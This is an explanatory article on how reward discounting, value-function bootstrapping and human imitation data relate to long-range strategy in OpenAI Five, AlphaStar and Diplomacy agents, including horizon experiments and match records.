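# Long-range strategy and short reward horizons in game-playing AI

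## What a reward horizon is, and how the game-playing agents differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The reward horizon is how far ahead rewards can be and still appreciably affect what the program learns to do. It can be far shorter than the task. This gap became a research question with several game-playing programs from around 2020. They used strategies that take much of a match to succeed, although some part of their design extended only minutes, seconds or a single turn ahead.

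The clearest case is OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that plays the video game Dota 2, in which a match lasts about 45 minutes. When OpenAI (2018) first described the system, its training gave a reward five minutes away half the weight of an immediate one, so at the start of a match, victory carried about 0.2% of its full weight. The networks still passed up gold early on to group together and take the enemy's towers. They also repeatedly gave up their own safest part of the map for control of the opponent's. OpenAI took this as a sign that "the system is truly optimizing over a long horizon".

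That conclusion may be right, but it contains several claims. The same debate also includes AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the game StarCraft II, and a line of agents for the board game Diplomacy, but these are different cases. Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind did not discount future reward. The Diplomacy agents combine a shallow search with a learned estimate of how the game will end.

### Reward, discounting and the half-life

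A reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation of the game and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. The policy here is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports about 159 million of them for the final OpenAI Five. The agent also occasionally receives a reward, which is a number. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one match. Training changes the adjustable numbers so that the agent becomes more likely to take actions that led to more reward than expected and less likely to take those that led to less.

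A win-only reward comes once, for the final result. A shaped reward also includes rewards for intermediate events that usually accompany winning. OpenAI chose a shaped reward for OpenAI Five, based mostly on things human players track, such as net worth, kills and deaths. In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

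Training aims to make a sum of future rewards as large as possible. Choi (2020), in *AlphaStar*, a thesis by one of that system's lead authors, gives two versions of the sum. Writing r₀ for the reward now, r₁ for the reward one step later and so on, the undiscounted version is

R = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

and the discounted version is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so the weight shrinks exponentially.

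To turn γ into a length of time, imagine a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The discounted sum is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Plain addition over 1/(1 − γ) steps would give the same total, so that many steps is the distance over which the agent in effect adds up its rewards. Multiplying by T, the length of a step in game time, gives the reward horizon that Berner and colleagues use:

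H = T/(1 − γ)

The reward half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half. Setting γⁿ = ½ and solving for n gives n = ln 2/(−ln γ) steps. For γ close to 1, this is about 0.69/(1 − γ), or 0.69 times the horizon.

OpenAI's 2018 figure of "five minutes" for OpenAI Five is a half-life, the delay at which a reward keeps half its weight. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and the agent acted on every fourth frame, so a step lasted 0.133 seconds. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9997, the half-life is 2,310 steps, or 307 seconds. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 3,333 steps, or about 443 seconds, a little under seven and a half minutes. A reward ten minutes away keeps about a quarter of its weight, one fifteen minutes away keeps about an eighth, and one 45 minutes away keeps about one part in 440.

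A reward exactly one horizon away still has 37% of its weight, and a large enough reward can matter well beyond that. Comparing a half-life from one source with a horizon from another can make the difference between systems look bigger than it is. OpenAI's 2018 account gives half-lives, while Berner and colleagues give horizons. They report that the later training run, which produced the agent that beat the world champions in April 2019, ended with a horizon of 840 seconds (14 minutes), equivalent to a half-life of just under ten minutes. With this setting, a win 45 minutes away keeps about 4% of its weight, which is small but some eighteen times what the 2018 setting allowed, so the later agent's long-range strategy is less puzzling than the 2018 system's.

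### How a distant result reaches an early move

Learning from whole matches was impractical for OpenAI because a single training game could take up to two hours. Early in the project, the machines collected complete games, but by the time the data arrived, the network had gone through thousands of updates, so learning from it was often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent off play in segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time. The learning updates used samples of 16 steps from those segments, about two seconds each.

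Such a sample almost never contains the end of a match, so training also uses a value function, which is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from the present situation. Training improves this estimate alongside the policy. The estimate is the baseline for judging whether an action led to more reward than expected, and it also stands in for the rewards that would come after the sample ends.

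Training the value function on its own later estimates is bootstrapping. If V(s) is the estimate for situation s, and the next step brings reward r and situation s′, the basic rule moves V(s) towards

r + γV(s′)

When a team wins, the last segment of the match contains the win, so the estimates for situations shortly before a win go up. When a segment from another match ends in a similar situation, the raised estimate becomes part of its target, and the estimates for still earlier situations rise too. OpenAI trained an additional predictor of the match result in the same way. Its target in the final segment was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In every other segment, the target was the predictor's own estimate at the segment's end. A 45-minute match has about 80 segments, so information about the result can take dozens of these updates, spread over many games, to affect the estimates for the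 opening.

Bootstrapping lets an agent learn from rewards beyond a short update window, but those rewards are still discounted, because every step backwards multiplies the estimate by γ again.

A value function does not make long games easy by itself. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research problem, tested agents whose updates covered 40 steps, or roughly 13 seconds of play. It ran 100 experiments for each method, each 600 million steps long. Even with the best settings, no agent won the full game against the easy built-in opponent. Without any wins, the value function had no winning reward to pass back to earlier steps. The experiment cannot show whether the short window was to blame, since exploration was at least as serious an obstacle.

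### The three games

Dota 2 sets two teams of five players against each other on a square map with a base in each of two opposite corners. Each player controls one hero. A team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. Heroes also collect gold, buy items and fight over towers along the lanes between the bases. Each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. A long-range strategy here usually means taking less now for a better position later. A team might, for example, accept less gold in the first minutes in return for towers and freedom of movement that decide fights much later. Trading one safe lane for the other is one such strategy. The professional commentator Blitz told OpenAI that learning it had taken eight years of play and a tip from a professional team.

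StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, then gathers resources, constructs buildings, researches technologies and raises an army. A player who has no buildings left loses. Much of the strategy is deciding what to build when, because each building opens some options and delays others. Choi's example is an attack with Banshees, aircraft that can turn invisible. The player has to scout the opponent's defences, construct a chain of buildings, produce the aircraft, research the cloaking technology and then carry out the attack well. If any of these is missing, the player is worse off than if they had never started. The strategy is very hard to find by trial and error because no step along the way brings any reward.

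Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of these centres (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*). Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's move, and winning without such help is almost impossible, although only one player can win. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. A long strategy is a campaign, such as securing one flank, leaving a neighbour alone for some years of game time, and then attacking that neighbour when a third power is busy elsewhere.

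### Five lengths that are easy to confuse

Statements such as "it only looked five minutes ahead" can refer to different quantities, one of which is the length of the match. That length isn't fixed. OpenAI Five's early versions often won in under 20 minutes when they got ahead, and a shorter match leaves less time between the agent's horizon and the end of the match.

The reward horizon is how far into the future rewards count in training. The update window is the stretch of play used in one learning update, and it can be hundreds of times shorter than the reward horizon without changing which rewards count. Most agents learn from windows of fixed length. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on an agent for the board game Stratego, presents learning from full games as a departure from what most agents do. A short window also doesn't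 limit memory during play. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both carry an internal state from step to step, so something observed early in a match can affect an action much later.

Lookahead is explicit search through possible future moves during play, as in a chess program. Gray and colleagues observe that search played a part in almost every major success of game-playing AI, with real-time strategy games as the big exception. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar chose actions directly from observations, without search, so whatever foresight they had must be in the trained network. SearchBot, the Diplomacy agent of Gray and colleagues, searches only over its choices for the current turn. It then plays out two or three movement phases with a policy learned from human games and uses a value function to estimate the likely final score.

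The span of the strategy is the least exact of the five, because an observer has to decide when a strategy starts and when it brings results. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, annotated a game that SearchBot played as Germany. He followed its play from the opening in 1901, through a preference for Scandinavia over the English centres in 1903 and an advance into Russia in 1904, to 1907, when he judged that the position ought to win. That is about fourteen movement phases. Goff also pointed out that the opponents defended weakly and that Turkey blundered, and Gray and colleagues offer the commentary only as anecdote.

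| | OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | SearchBot (Diplomacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | about 45 minutes, 20,000 steps | about 10 minutes, thousands of actions | many game years, two movement phases a year |
| Reward horizon | 7.4 minutes in June 2018, 14 minutes by the end of the later run | no discount, so the whole match | no discount; the value function predicts the final score |
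| Update window | 16 steps (2 seconds), cut from 34-second segments | 64 steps (about 24 seconds) | single positions from human games |
| Lookahead | none | none | the current turn, then 2 or 3 movement phases played out |
| Span of strategy observed | many minutes, from early map control to its later payoff | minutes, from a build order to the army it allows | about seven game years in one annotated game |

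DeepMind did not discount AlphaStar's reward for winning. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, applied "without a discount to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". A later DeepMind paper, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), likewise sets the return at every step equal to the reward on the last step. The result therefore counts as much in the return for building the first worker as in the return for the final attack. This means AlphaStar is not an example of long-range strategy despite a short reward horizon.

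AlphaStar did have a short update window. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a small-scale rebuild of the system, lists AlphaStar's training sequences at 64 steps. Vinyals and colleagues give an average of 370 milliseconds between observations, so each sequence covers about 24 seconds of a ten-minute match. AlphaStar is therefore relevant to whether bootstrapping can link distant events, but not to discounting. SearchBot is even further from the original puzzle because it learned by imitation, with no reward signal in the usual sense. Its short horizon is how far it looks ahead.

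### Pattern, plan and goal

There remains the question of what long-range play would show about the system that produces it. Three things can be true separately.

The behaviour may have a long-range pattern, meaning that actions benefit the player much later in the match. Replays can establish this, and the term "long-range strategy" means only that such a pattern exists. A beginner who copies a build order from a guide produces the same kind of pattern without understanding what the fourth building is for.

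The system may also represent a plan, meaning that something inside it stands for the later stage and guides the present action. Berner and colleagues ask whether their own agent plans on attacking a tower or "opportunistically" deals the most damage it can in the next few seconds. Both can produce the same behavior for quite a while, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network, or situations in which a planner and a good opportunist would act differently.

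Finally, the system may have a long-range goal, meaning that it may act to bring about an outcome beyond its reward horizon or after the episode has ended. This is a much stronger claim than the other two. A builder on a ten-year bridge project may care only about the next monthly wage, even though the work has a ten-year pattern and follows a ten-year plan. Similarly, a Dota 2 agent might fight for map control because control raises its expected reward over the next few minutes, while the eventual win adds almost nothing to that reward. When OpenAI refers to "truly optimizing over a long horizon", it starts with a pattern and comes close to making a claim about what the system values, which needs a further argument.

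People disagree about what these agents show about short reward horizons and long-range strategy. One view, based mainly on OpenAI Five, is that short horizons are no real barrier to long-range strategy once training is large enough. Another is that people supplied the long-range part, through the human games that AlphaStar imitated and the rewards that designers wrote by hand. A third is that training on short stretches keeps a system's aims short too, however far the patterns in its play extend.

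## The view that short reward horizons are no barrier: OpenAI Five

OpenAI chose Dota 2 because the game looked too hard for existing methods. A match takes some 20,000 steps, and reinforcement learning researchers, including OpenAI's own, generally believed that tasks this long would need fundamentally new techniques. One candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top layer picks subgoals that each last many steps and a lower layer carries them out. If the top layer of a Dota agent picked a new subgoal every 30 seconds, it would make 90 choices in a 45-minute match, and working out which of them won the match would be much easier than doing so for 20,000 steps.

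OpenAI Five has no such layers. OpenAI trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm from 2017. PPO makes actions more or less likely in the usual way, but stops adjusting an action's probability once it has changed by about 20%. By June 2018 this was enough to beat amateur teams, and OpenAI concluded that researchers had underrated existing algorithms, provided they were run at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring. In April 2019, after OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OpenAI again said it had expected to need ideas like hierarchical learning, and wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

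The case is stronger because OpenAI Five also played without search. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018), a blog post from the month after the first announcement, contrasts it with AlphaGo, the Go program that searched many lines of play in depth.

### Long by the standards of 2018, short by the standards of a match

OpenAI thought that its training had successfully optimised over a long horizon. A later reader might draw the broader conclusion that training on a short horizon had produced strategy extending beyond that horizon, but that was not OpenAI's conclusion.

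OpenAI Five's five-minute reward half-life was long for the time. For comparison, OpenAI listed the longest half-lives in three earlier papers: half a second in the original PPO paper, 4.4 seconds for the Rainbow algorithm, and 46 seconds in *Observe and Look Further*. Five minutes is about 600 times the first of these and more than six times the last.

Five minutes is only a ninth of a 45-minute match. In a 2018 forum post summarising the announcement, the pseudonymous writer gwern called the time horizons "absurdly short" and thought the most interesting result was that PPO could learn long-range planning with enough brute force. A commenter in the same thread was impressed that updates covering just over two seconds of play could produce actions whose benefits came several minutes later.

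Both readings fit the same facts, and the choice between them depends on how soon the strategies brought rewards. Suppose a team gives up one lane and gets towers and gold in return within ten minutes. With a five-minute half-life, those rewards keep at least a quarter of their weight, so the agent is doing what its training rewarded. If the main benefit is instead a fight won half an hour later, that reward keeps only 1/64 of its weight, and something else has to explain why the agent learned the trade. OpenAI's later practice is closer to its own narrow reading. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) concerns a model trained specifically for long-running tasks, although that choice doesn't test what shorter training could have done.

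### How the training worked over time

OpenAI lengthened the horizon as its agents improved. While training the June 2018 agent, it raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. The run that produced the agent that beat the champions started on 30 June 2018 with a horizon of 60 seconds and ended with one of 840 seconds. Berner and colleagues changed settings like these when progress levelled off, and later reversed some of the changes. They do not claim that the final values were the best.

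The table converts each setting into a half-life and the weight that a win 45 minutes away would have. It includes Rerun, a second full training run that OpenAI carried out after the matches against people.

| Setting | Reward horizon | Half-life | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 agent, start of training | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| June 2018 agent, end of training | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | about 0.2% |
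| Final OpenAI Five, start of training | 1 minute | 42 seconds | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Final OpenAI Five, end of training | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | about 4% |
| Rerun, start of training | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes | about 1 in 3.3 million |
| Rerun, end of training | 6 minutes | 4.2 minutes | about 1 in 1,800 |

With the starting settings, the match result had practically no weight in the opening, so the agent could learn early play only from rewards that came sooner.

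By the end of the final run, the horizon had grown to 14 minutes. OpenAI Five's two games against OG, the world champions, lasted 38 minutes 18 seconds and 20 minutes 51 seconds. At that horizon, a win has about 6.5% of its full weight at the first step of the longer game and about 23% at the first step of the shorter one. Citing the victory over OG as an example of play with a five-minute horizon mistakenly combines the 2019 result with the 2018 setting.

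The horizon determines how much a distant reward counts. Whether the agent can learn from that reward also depends on how training assigns credit to single actions, and here the stretches of time are much shorter. OpenAI used a method called generalized advantage estimation. It starts from the surprise at each step, meaning how far the reward and the new situation differ from what the value function V had predicted:

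δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The credit for the action at step t is a weighted sum of the surprises that follow:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

OpenAI set λ to 0.95, so the weight on later prediction errors halves about every 13 or 14 steps, or 1.8 seconds, and the sum stops at the end of each 34-second segment of play. An action can get credit for a tower that falls five minutes later only if the value function's estimate rises within seconds of the action. Almost everything the agent learned about the longer run therefore had to come through the value function's estimates, which makes the two-second update window less surprising.

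The short window did restrict how the network learned to use its memory. Each update traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so no single update could connect something the network stored in minute three to its usefulness in minute ten. The network could still learn to keep information for minutes, but probably only information that also improved its choices or estimates from moment to moment, such as which enemy heroes had gone missing.

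### What scale and exploration contributed

Credit that passes through many rounds of estimates is weak and noisy, but averaging over more play reduces the noise. At its peak, OpenAI's system used about 2.9 million steps for one update, or about 109 hours of game time. By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota against itself.

Commenters in gwern's thread passed on a technical argument for why this might be enough. According to them, an OpenAI researcher had said that the noise in the updates grows only in proportion to the number of actions, so a task ten times as long would need roughly ten times the data. One of them later reported a correction from the same researcher. As the commenter understood it, the noise grows exponentially with the difficulty of exploration, and self-play and the shaped reward had kept it under control. This account is second-hand,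 but if it is right, OpenAI's condition about exploration is as important as the one about scale, because a long task is feasible if the agent keeps finding useful behaviour by chance but can be hopeless if it doesn't.

OpenAI used a standard algorithm but made many adjustments to the training environment to help the agent discover useful strategies by chance. For example, Dota has a powerful neutral monster called Roshan, which killed the early agents whenever they went near it. By the time they were strong enough to beat it, they would already have learned never to approach. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health at random in training games, sometimes close to zero, so that even weak agents occasionally succeeded. OpenAI also varied the heroes' starting strength, speed and gold.

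The controlled tests of scale mainly show that it sped up learning. Berner and colleagues compared updates of different sizes in small experiments, and with eight times as much data per update, the agent needed about 2.5 times fewer updates to reach a given level. They tested only early training and suspected that the benefit grows later. The experiments don't show whether a smaller system would eventually have learned the same strategies.

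### The strategies

The June 2018 agent's most impressive strategy was to give up its own safe lane in exchange for its opponents' safe lane, to force the fighting onto the side of the map that they found harder to defend. The agent also left the opening phase of the match sooner than its opponents, by ambushing heroes who strayed too far forward and by gathering to take towers before the other team could organise a response. It gave its support heroes a lot of early gold, although human teams usually give these heroes the lowest priority.

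Each of these choices gives up something now for a benefit fairly soon afterward. According to OpenAI, the unusual distribution of gold let the team's damage peak earlier, so it could press its advantage and win fast. An agent with a half-life of five minutes might be expected to play this way, investing for a few minutes and preferring plans that bring the decisive moment forward.

The rules of the matches up to 9 August 2018 also suited this style. Each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that carries items from the shop, and the couriers kept delivering healing supplies. In a normal match, a badly hurt hero has to stop fighting and recover. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes OpenAI Five's constant pressure on the enemy base to the extra couriers, so what looked like a strategic preference was partly a sensible response to the modified rules.

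Grouping up is also hard to interpret. In 2018 OpenAI took it as evidence of long-horizon optimisation. In the later paper, Berner and colleagues describe a stage at which all five heroes liked to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came. They regarded this as a trap that gave higher reward in the short term but lower reward in the long term, because the team lost the resources of the other lanes. To correct it, they assigned heroes to lanes at random in training and penalised them for leaving, though a later test showed that this had made little difference. The two accounts may both be right, since gathering briefly for a tower is different from staying together all the time. A replay that shows five heroes together may therefore not be enough to tell whether the agent is pursuing short-term or long-term reward.

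The final agent's style changed over its ten months of training. At first it sought large fights and neglected to build up resources. This won some games quickly, but if the opponents avoided the early fights, the agent fell behind and could not recover. Later it concentrated gold on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and when it was behind it avoided fights and gathered resources. This more patient style developed during the run in which the horizon grew from one minute to 14. A longer horizon would produce such a change, but so might many thousands more years of practice. Berner and colleagues don't give dates for the increases in the horizon, so the change in style can't be matched to them.

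One difference from human play that remained to the end was OpenAI Five's readiness to use consumable items and abilities that take a long time to recharge, which people tend to save for a better opportunity. This could be a mistake caused by discounting the future, but it could also be good play if people save too much, and OpenAI Five was beating those people. Berner and colleagues warn that the playing style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it.

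### The results against people

In August 2018 OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against a team of players in the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. It lost to professional teams later that month. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG by two games to none.

From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI counted 3,140 of these games as wins because the opponents left before the end. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

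The public games mostly show that the agent was hard to exploit. Probably few of the opponents could test its long-range strategy, since a team that loses every early fight never reaches the stage where strategy would decide the match. OG could, so its two games are better evidence for the view that short horizons are no barrier. In those games, any weakness in the agent's foresight was not enough to make it lose to the best human team. But the games can't show how much of the winning was due to strategy, because strong execution can make up for a mediocre plan. OpenAI Five reacted in about 217 milliseconds on average and saw all the available information at every step, whereas a person has to click through the map to get it.

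### The horizon experiment

Berner and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon directly. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training several times with different horizons, keeping one copy at 180 seconds as a control. They then measured how often each new version beat the original agent. They started with a skilled agent because they expected only skilled agents to plan over long horizons.

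Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest the team tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank towards the top of the range. Berner and colleagues concluded that their training could assign credit correctly over such times and learn to maximise rewards that far ahead.

The design supports that conclusion quite well. All the versions had the same starting point, and the control rules out extra training alone as the explanation for the difference. The experiment is the clearest evidence that PPO, with its two-second windows, could use rewards many minutes away.

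The same result counts against the stronger claim that the length of the horizon makes no difference to strategy. Lengthening the horizon helped, so the agent with the 180-second horizon had been missing something. It is unclear how much it had been missing in human terms, because the opponent was always the agent's own earlier self. The experiment also stops at 12 minutes, about a quarter of a typical match, so it doesn't show whether an agent would gain anything from a horizon as long as the match.

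The shrinking gains have more than one possible explanation. Going from a 3-minute to a 6-minute horizon multiplies the weight of a win 45 minutes away by about 1,800, and going from 6 to 12 multiplies it by about 43. Perhaps most of what matters in Dota takes effect within several minutes, so a longer horizon has little to add. But a longer horizon also adds noise, since it counts more later events that have nothing to do with the action being evaluated, and training may have been reaching the limit of what it could detect through that noise.

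### Rerun

OpenAI trained the final agent while the game and OpenAI's own code kept changing. Over ten months it made more than twenty changes to the running system, a practice it called surgery. To check how much time and computation surgery had saved, it trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the finished environment. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation used to train the first agent.

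Rerun began with a horizon of 180 seconds, and around day 20 OpenAI started raising it to 360. OpenAI planned to raise it further to 840 seconds, as in the original run, but Rerun matched the original's skill before then. OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a player acting at random scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. Rerun scored 232 when its horizon began to rise and 258 by day 42. OpenAI stopped the run once it was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

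Rerun's success against the original agent is probably the best single piece of evidence for this view. Rerun gave a win 45 minutes away about 1/1,800 of its full weight, roughly one-seventieth of the weight given by the agent it beat. Berner and colleagues list the original run's increase in horizon from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out not to matter, because Rerun did without it. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they expect that Rerun would have improved further, partly because its horizon had not yet reached the final setting.

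The two agents differed in much besides the horizon, which the comparison was not designed to test. Rerun had the full-sized network from the first day and used a schedule of settings that OpenAI had simplified based on experience. It also trained entirely on the version of Dota in which the two agents played each other. The original agent had moved to the newest version of the game only on 5 April 2019, two and a half weeks before OpenAI switched it off. It also still had leftovers from earlier designs, and OpenAI concluded that repeated surgery had left it stuck at a lower level than an agent trained from scratch could reach. Any of these differences could have outweighed the benefit of a longer horizon.

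Rerun therefore does not contradict the horizon experiment. A six-minute horizon was enough for play at this level, given a clean start. Only a third run could have shown whether Rerun would have played even better with a 14-minute horizon.

### The long games

If a short horizon did weaken OpenAI Five's strategy, the weakness would probably show most in long matches, where early decisions have the most time to matter. The record seems to show this pattern. Berner and colleagues list 20 games against strong human teams, not counting four warm-up games against OpenAI staff and audience members. OpenAI Five won all twelve games that ended within 35 minutes but lost five of the eight longer ones.

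| Date | Opponent | Length | Result | OpenAI Five's heroes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | team of commentators and former professionals | 35:47 | loss | chosen by the audience |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 48:46 | loss | drafted |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 38:55 | loss | drafted |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 52:29 | loss | set in advance |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese professionals | 45:44 | loss | set in advance |
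| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 48:57 | win | set in advance |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 48:16 | win | set in advance |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 38:18 | win | drafted |

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the length of a match depends partly on who is winning. When OpenAI Five got ahead early, it usually won quickly, and in seven of the twelve short wins the human team surrendered. Matches that went past 35 minutes were those in which the humans had held out, so OpenAI Five was already doing less well than usual in them.

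The shortest of the five losses provides no evidence about the horizon, because the audience had deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for OpenAI Five. Before play began, the agent's win predictor gave it a 2.9% chance of winning (OpenAI, 2018).

OpenAI Five lost two games at The International, the Dota world championship, though OpenAI judged that it had a good chance for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both. Against paiN Gaming it recovered from a weak start and then lost to "high-level strategic pushes by human players". That is roughly how a team with good tactics and poor long-range strategy would lose. But other changes may also have contributed. The agent now had a single courier, which took away the steady healing its style had depended on, and OpenAI had begun training it under that rule only six days before publishing the results. Someone else had also chosen the heroes. OpenAI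 did not blame the courier, and thought that the agent needed more training and fixes for its bugs.

One of the agents had kept using its most powerful ability at the wrong moments, and some observers concluded that such systems would never be able to trade short-term gains for long-term wins. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, answered them in The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*. He recalled a semi-professional player who had repeatedly beaten an earlier one-against-one agent and attributed its losses to its strange habits. A week later the player lost to the agent, and he never beat it again, although it still had the same habits. Brockman argued that an odd-looking move is poor evidence of what a system will be unable to learn. This is a fair reply to the claim that such systems would never make these trades, but it doesn't settle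 whether the August 2018 agent was bad at them.

The best available reply is that OpenAI Five won all three games after August that lasted more than 35 minutes, including two with heroes set in advance, as at The International. OpenAI attributed the improvement between August and April to eight times more training computation, and the April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version. But the horizon also grew during the same training run, so the better results in long games could have come from more practice, a longer horizon or both.

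## The view that people supplied the strategy: AlphaStar and hand-made rewards

A sceptic can accept OpenAI Five's match record and still argue that people, not short-horizon training, supplied its long-range strategy. OpenAI's designers knew that taking towers helps a team reach the buildings behind them and win, and they rewarded each stage, so the agent never had to plan much beyond the next one. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions with delayed benefits, such as which items a hero saves up for. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on almost a million recorded human games, which included openings that players had refined over years. If the long-range strategy came from these sources, the agents' play is weak evidence that short horizons can produce it.

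AlphaStar is the best place to start testing the sceptic's claim that people supplied the strategy, because DeepMind measured how much the human games contributed. But DeepMind did not discount AlphaStar's reward, so AlphaStar alone cannot settle the question about horizons.

### What AlphaStar learned from human games

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, without any reward. Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units and buildings) to predict the human player's next action in 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. On Battle.net, the game's official online service, the resulting agents had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players.

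So imitation alone was enough to produce play with a long-range pattern, from an opening to the army it makes possible. DeepMind (2019) similarly reported that an earlier version of AlphaStar had learned by imitation the basics of both "macro", the players' word for building up an economy and an army, and "micro", the control of units in a fight.

DeepMind also extracted a short summary of the player's strategy, called z, from each replay. The summary listed the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them, and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. The network received z as an extra input, so it learned which actions belong to which strategy. DeepMind left z blank in 10% of cases, so the network also learned to play without it.

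Human play continued to shape AlphaStar during reinforcement learning. The agents started from the imitation policy, and training penalised them whenever their action probabilities diverged from that policy's. In some games, a main agent also received the z of a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it. For the build order, this reward depended on how many changes it would take to turn the agent's build order into the human's. In other games, the agent was free to choose its own strategy.

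DeepMind did all this to address the exploration problem that makes the Banshee attack hard to find by trial and error. An agent that already fights well with ground units does worse at first if it switches to aircraft. If it follows a human build order that includes aircraft, reinforcement learning can then improve how it uses them.

### AlphaStar without human data

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human data contributed by removing parts of it and retraining. They rated the resulting agents on an Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

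| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies (z) as well | 1,540 |

The easiest opponent built into StarCraft II scored 418 on this scale, and the built-in Elite opponent scored 603. AlphaStar without human data was therefore worse than the game's weakest built-in opponent, which is the sceptic's best evidence.

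The middle rows also support the sceptic. Agents that started from human play but were free to move away from it during reinforcement learning gained only 84 points over plain imitation. Adding the penalty, which kept them close to human play, gained another 380.

The experiment was much smaller than AlphaStar's main training run. It used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and 10 billion training steps. In the main run, each agent's learning machines processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or around 190 billion steps in total. The score of 149 therefore shows what this method could do from scratch with limited training. The agent also had no other help, such as shaped rewards or easier starting positions, so it may hardly ever have seen a convincing win to learn from.

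### How AlphaStar's reinforcement learning worked

AlphaStar's strategies started from human data, but the agents still had to learn which ones win. The match result came only at the end and each update covered about 24 seconds of play, so the value function had to carry information about the result back to earlier play, as it did in OpenAI Five. DeepMind combined several methods to do this.

The first, TD(λ), trains the value function. Basic bootstrapping takes its target from the next step, but the target could also be the estimate two steps later, or ten, which brings in news from further ahead but also more chance events. TD(λ) averages over all these possibilities. With no discount, the target for step t is

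Gₜ = rₜ + (1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the next estimate counts. At λ = 1, the target is the reward the agent actually received up to the end of the sequence, plus the value estimate at that point.

AlphaStar learned from games played by slightly earlier copies of itself, and V-trace corrects the policy updates for this old data. For each action, it divides the probability under the current policy by the probability under the older one and caps the result at 1, so actions that the agent would now rarely choose have little effect. In StarCraft this can discard too much useful data. An action has several parts and about 10²⁶ possible forms, so two policies can play almost identically and still differ in the probability they give one exact action. DeepMind reduced the problem by treating the type of action, its timing and the remaining parts separately.

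DeepMind also introduced the upgoing policy update, or UPGO. It gives an action credit for what followed, but only for as long as the agent's later moves were at least as good as expected:

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action was at least as good as the value function predicted

Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise

Suppose an agent prepares an attack with invisible aircraft and then flies them badly. Ordinary credit assignment would penalize the decision to construct the buildings that made the attack possible. UPGO follows the game only up to the first bad move and uses the value function's estimate from there, so the preparation still gets credit for the promising position it created. This method suits strategies that work only when every part is in place.

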